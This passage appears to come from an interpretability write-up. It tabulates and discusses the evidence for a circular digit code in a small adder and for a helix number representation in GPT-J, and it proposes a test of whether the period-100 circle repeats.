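| Rival formulas of equal size | A parabola fits almost equally well | Beats a polynomial on addition, but loses to nine principal components on three of six tasks |
| Recurrence | Known only in adders whose designers imposed it | Similar input codes in many language models, but a weaker helix for the sum in Llama |
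| Relaxing the size limit | Not run | Not needed, because nobody tried to make GPT-J small |
| Further ordinary training | Not run | Not needed, because GPT-J's training was already ordinary |
| Noise and rounding | Not run; a rough calculation suggests it tolerates errors of about 3% | Not run; the spacing of the numbers suggests good tolerance |
| Predicting mistakes | Not run | Partial: many errors are exactly 10 too high or too low, but a separate circle for each digit would also explain this |

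All three sources of artefact may have shaped the digit arc. The designer gave it its circular form. It probably fails to close because the size limit leaves room for only one circle. The label "circular" for the digits comes from the analysis, since a parabola would fit the ten points alone about as well.

The helix has much better support, but the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 have passed the most demanding tests, while the linear part adds little to the causal effect. The circle with period 100 is the most doubtful part, because we can't tell from the numbers 0 to 99 whether it repeats. GPT-J reads numbers up to at least 359 as single tokens, so researchers could fit that circle to the numbers below 100 and check where 117 and 217 fall. If the code repeats every 100, both should fall near 17.
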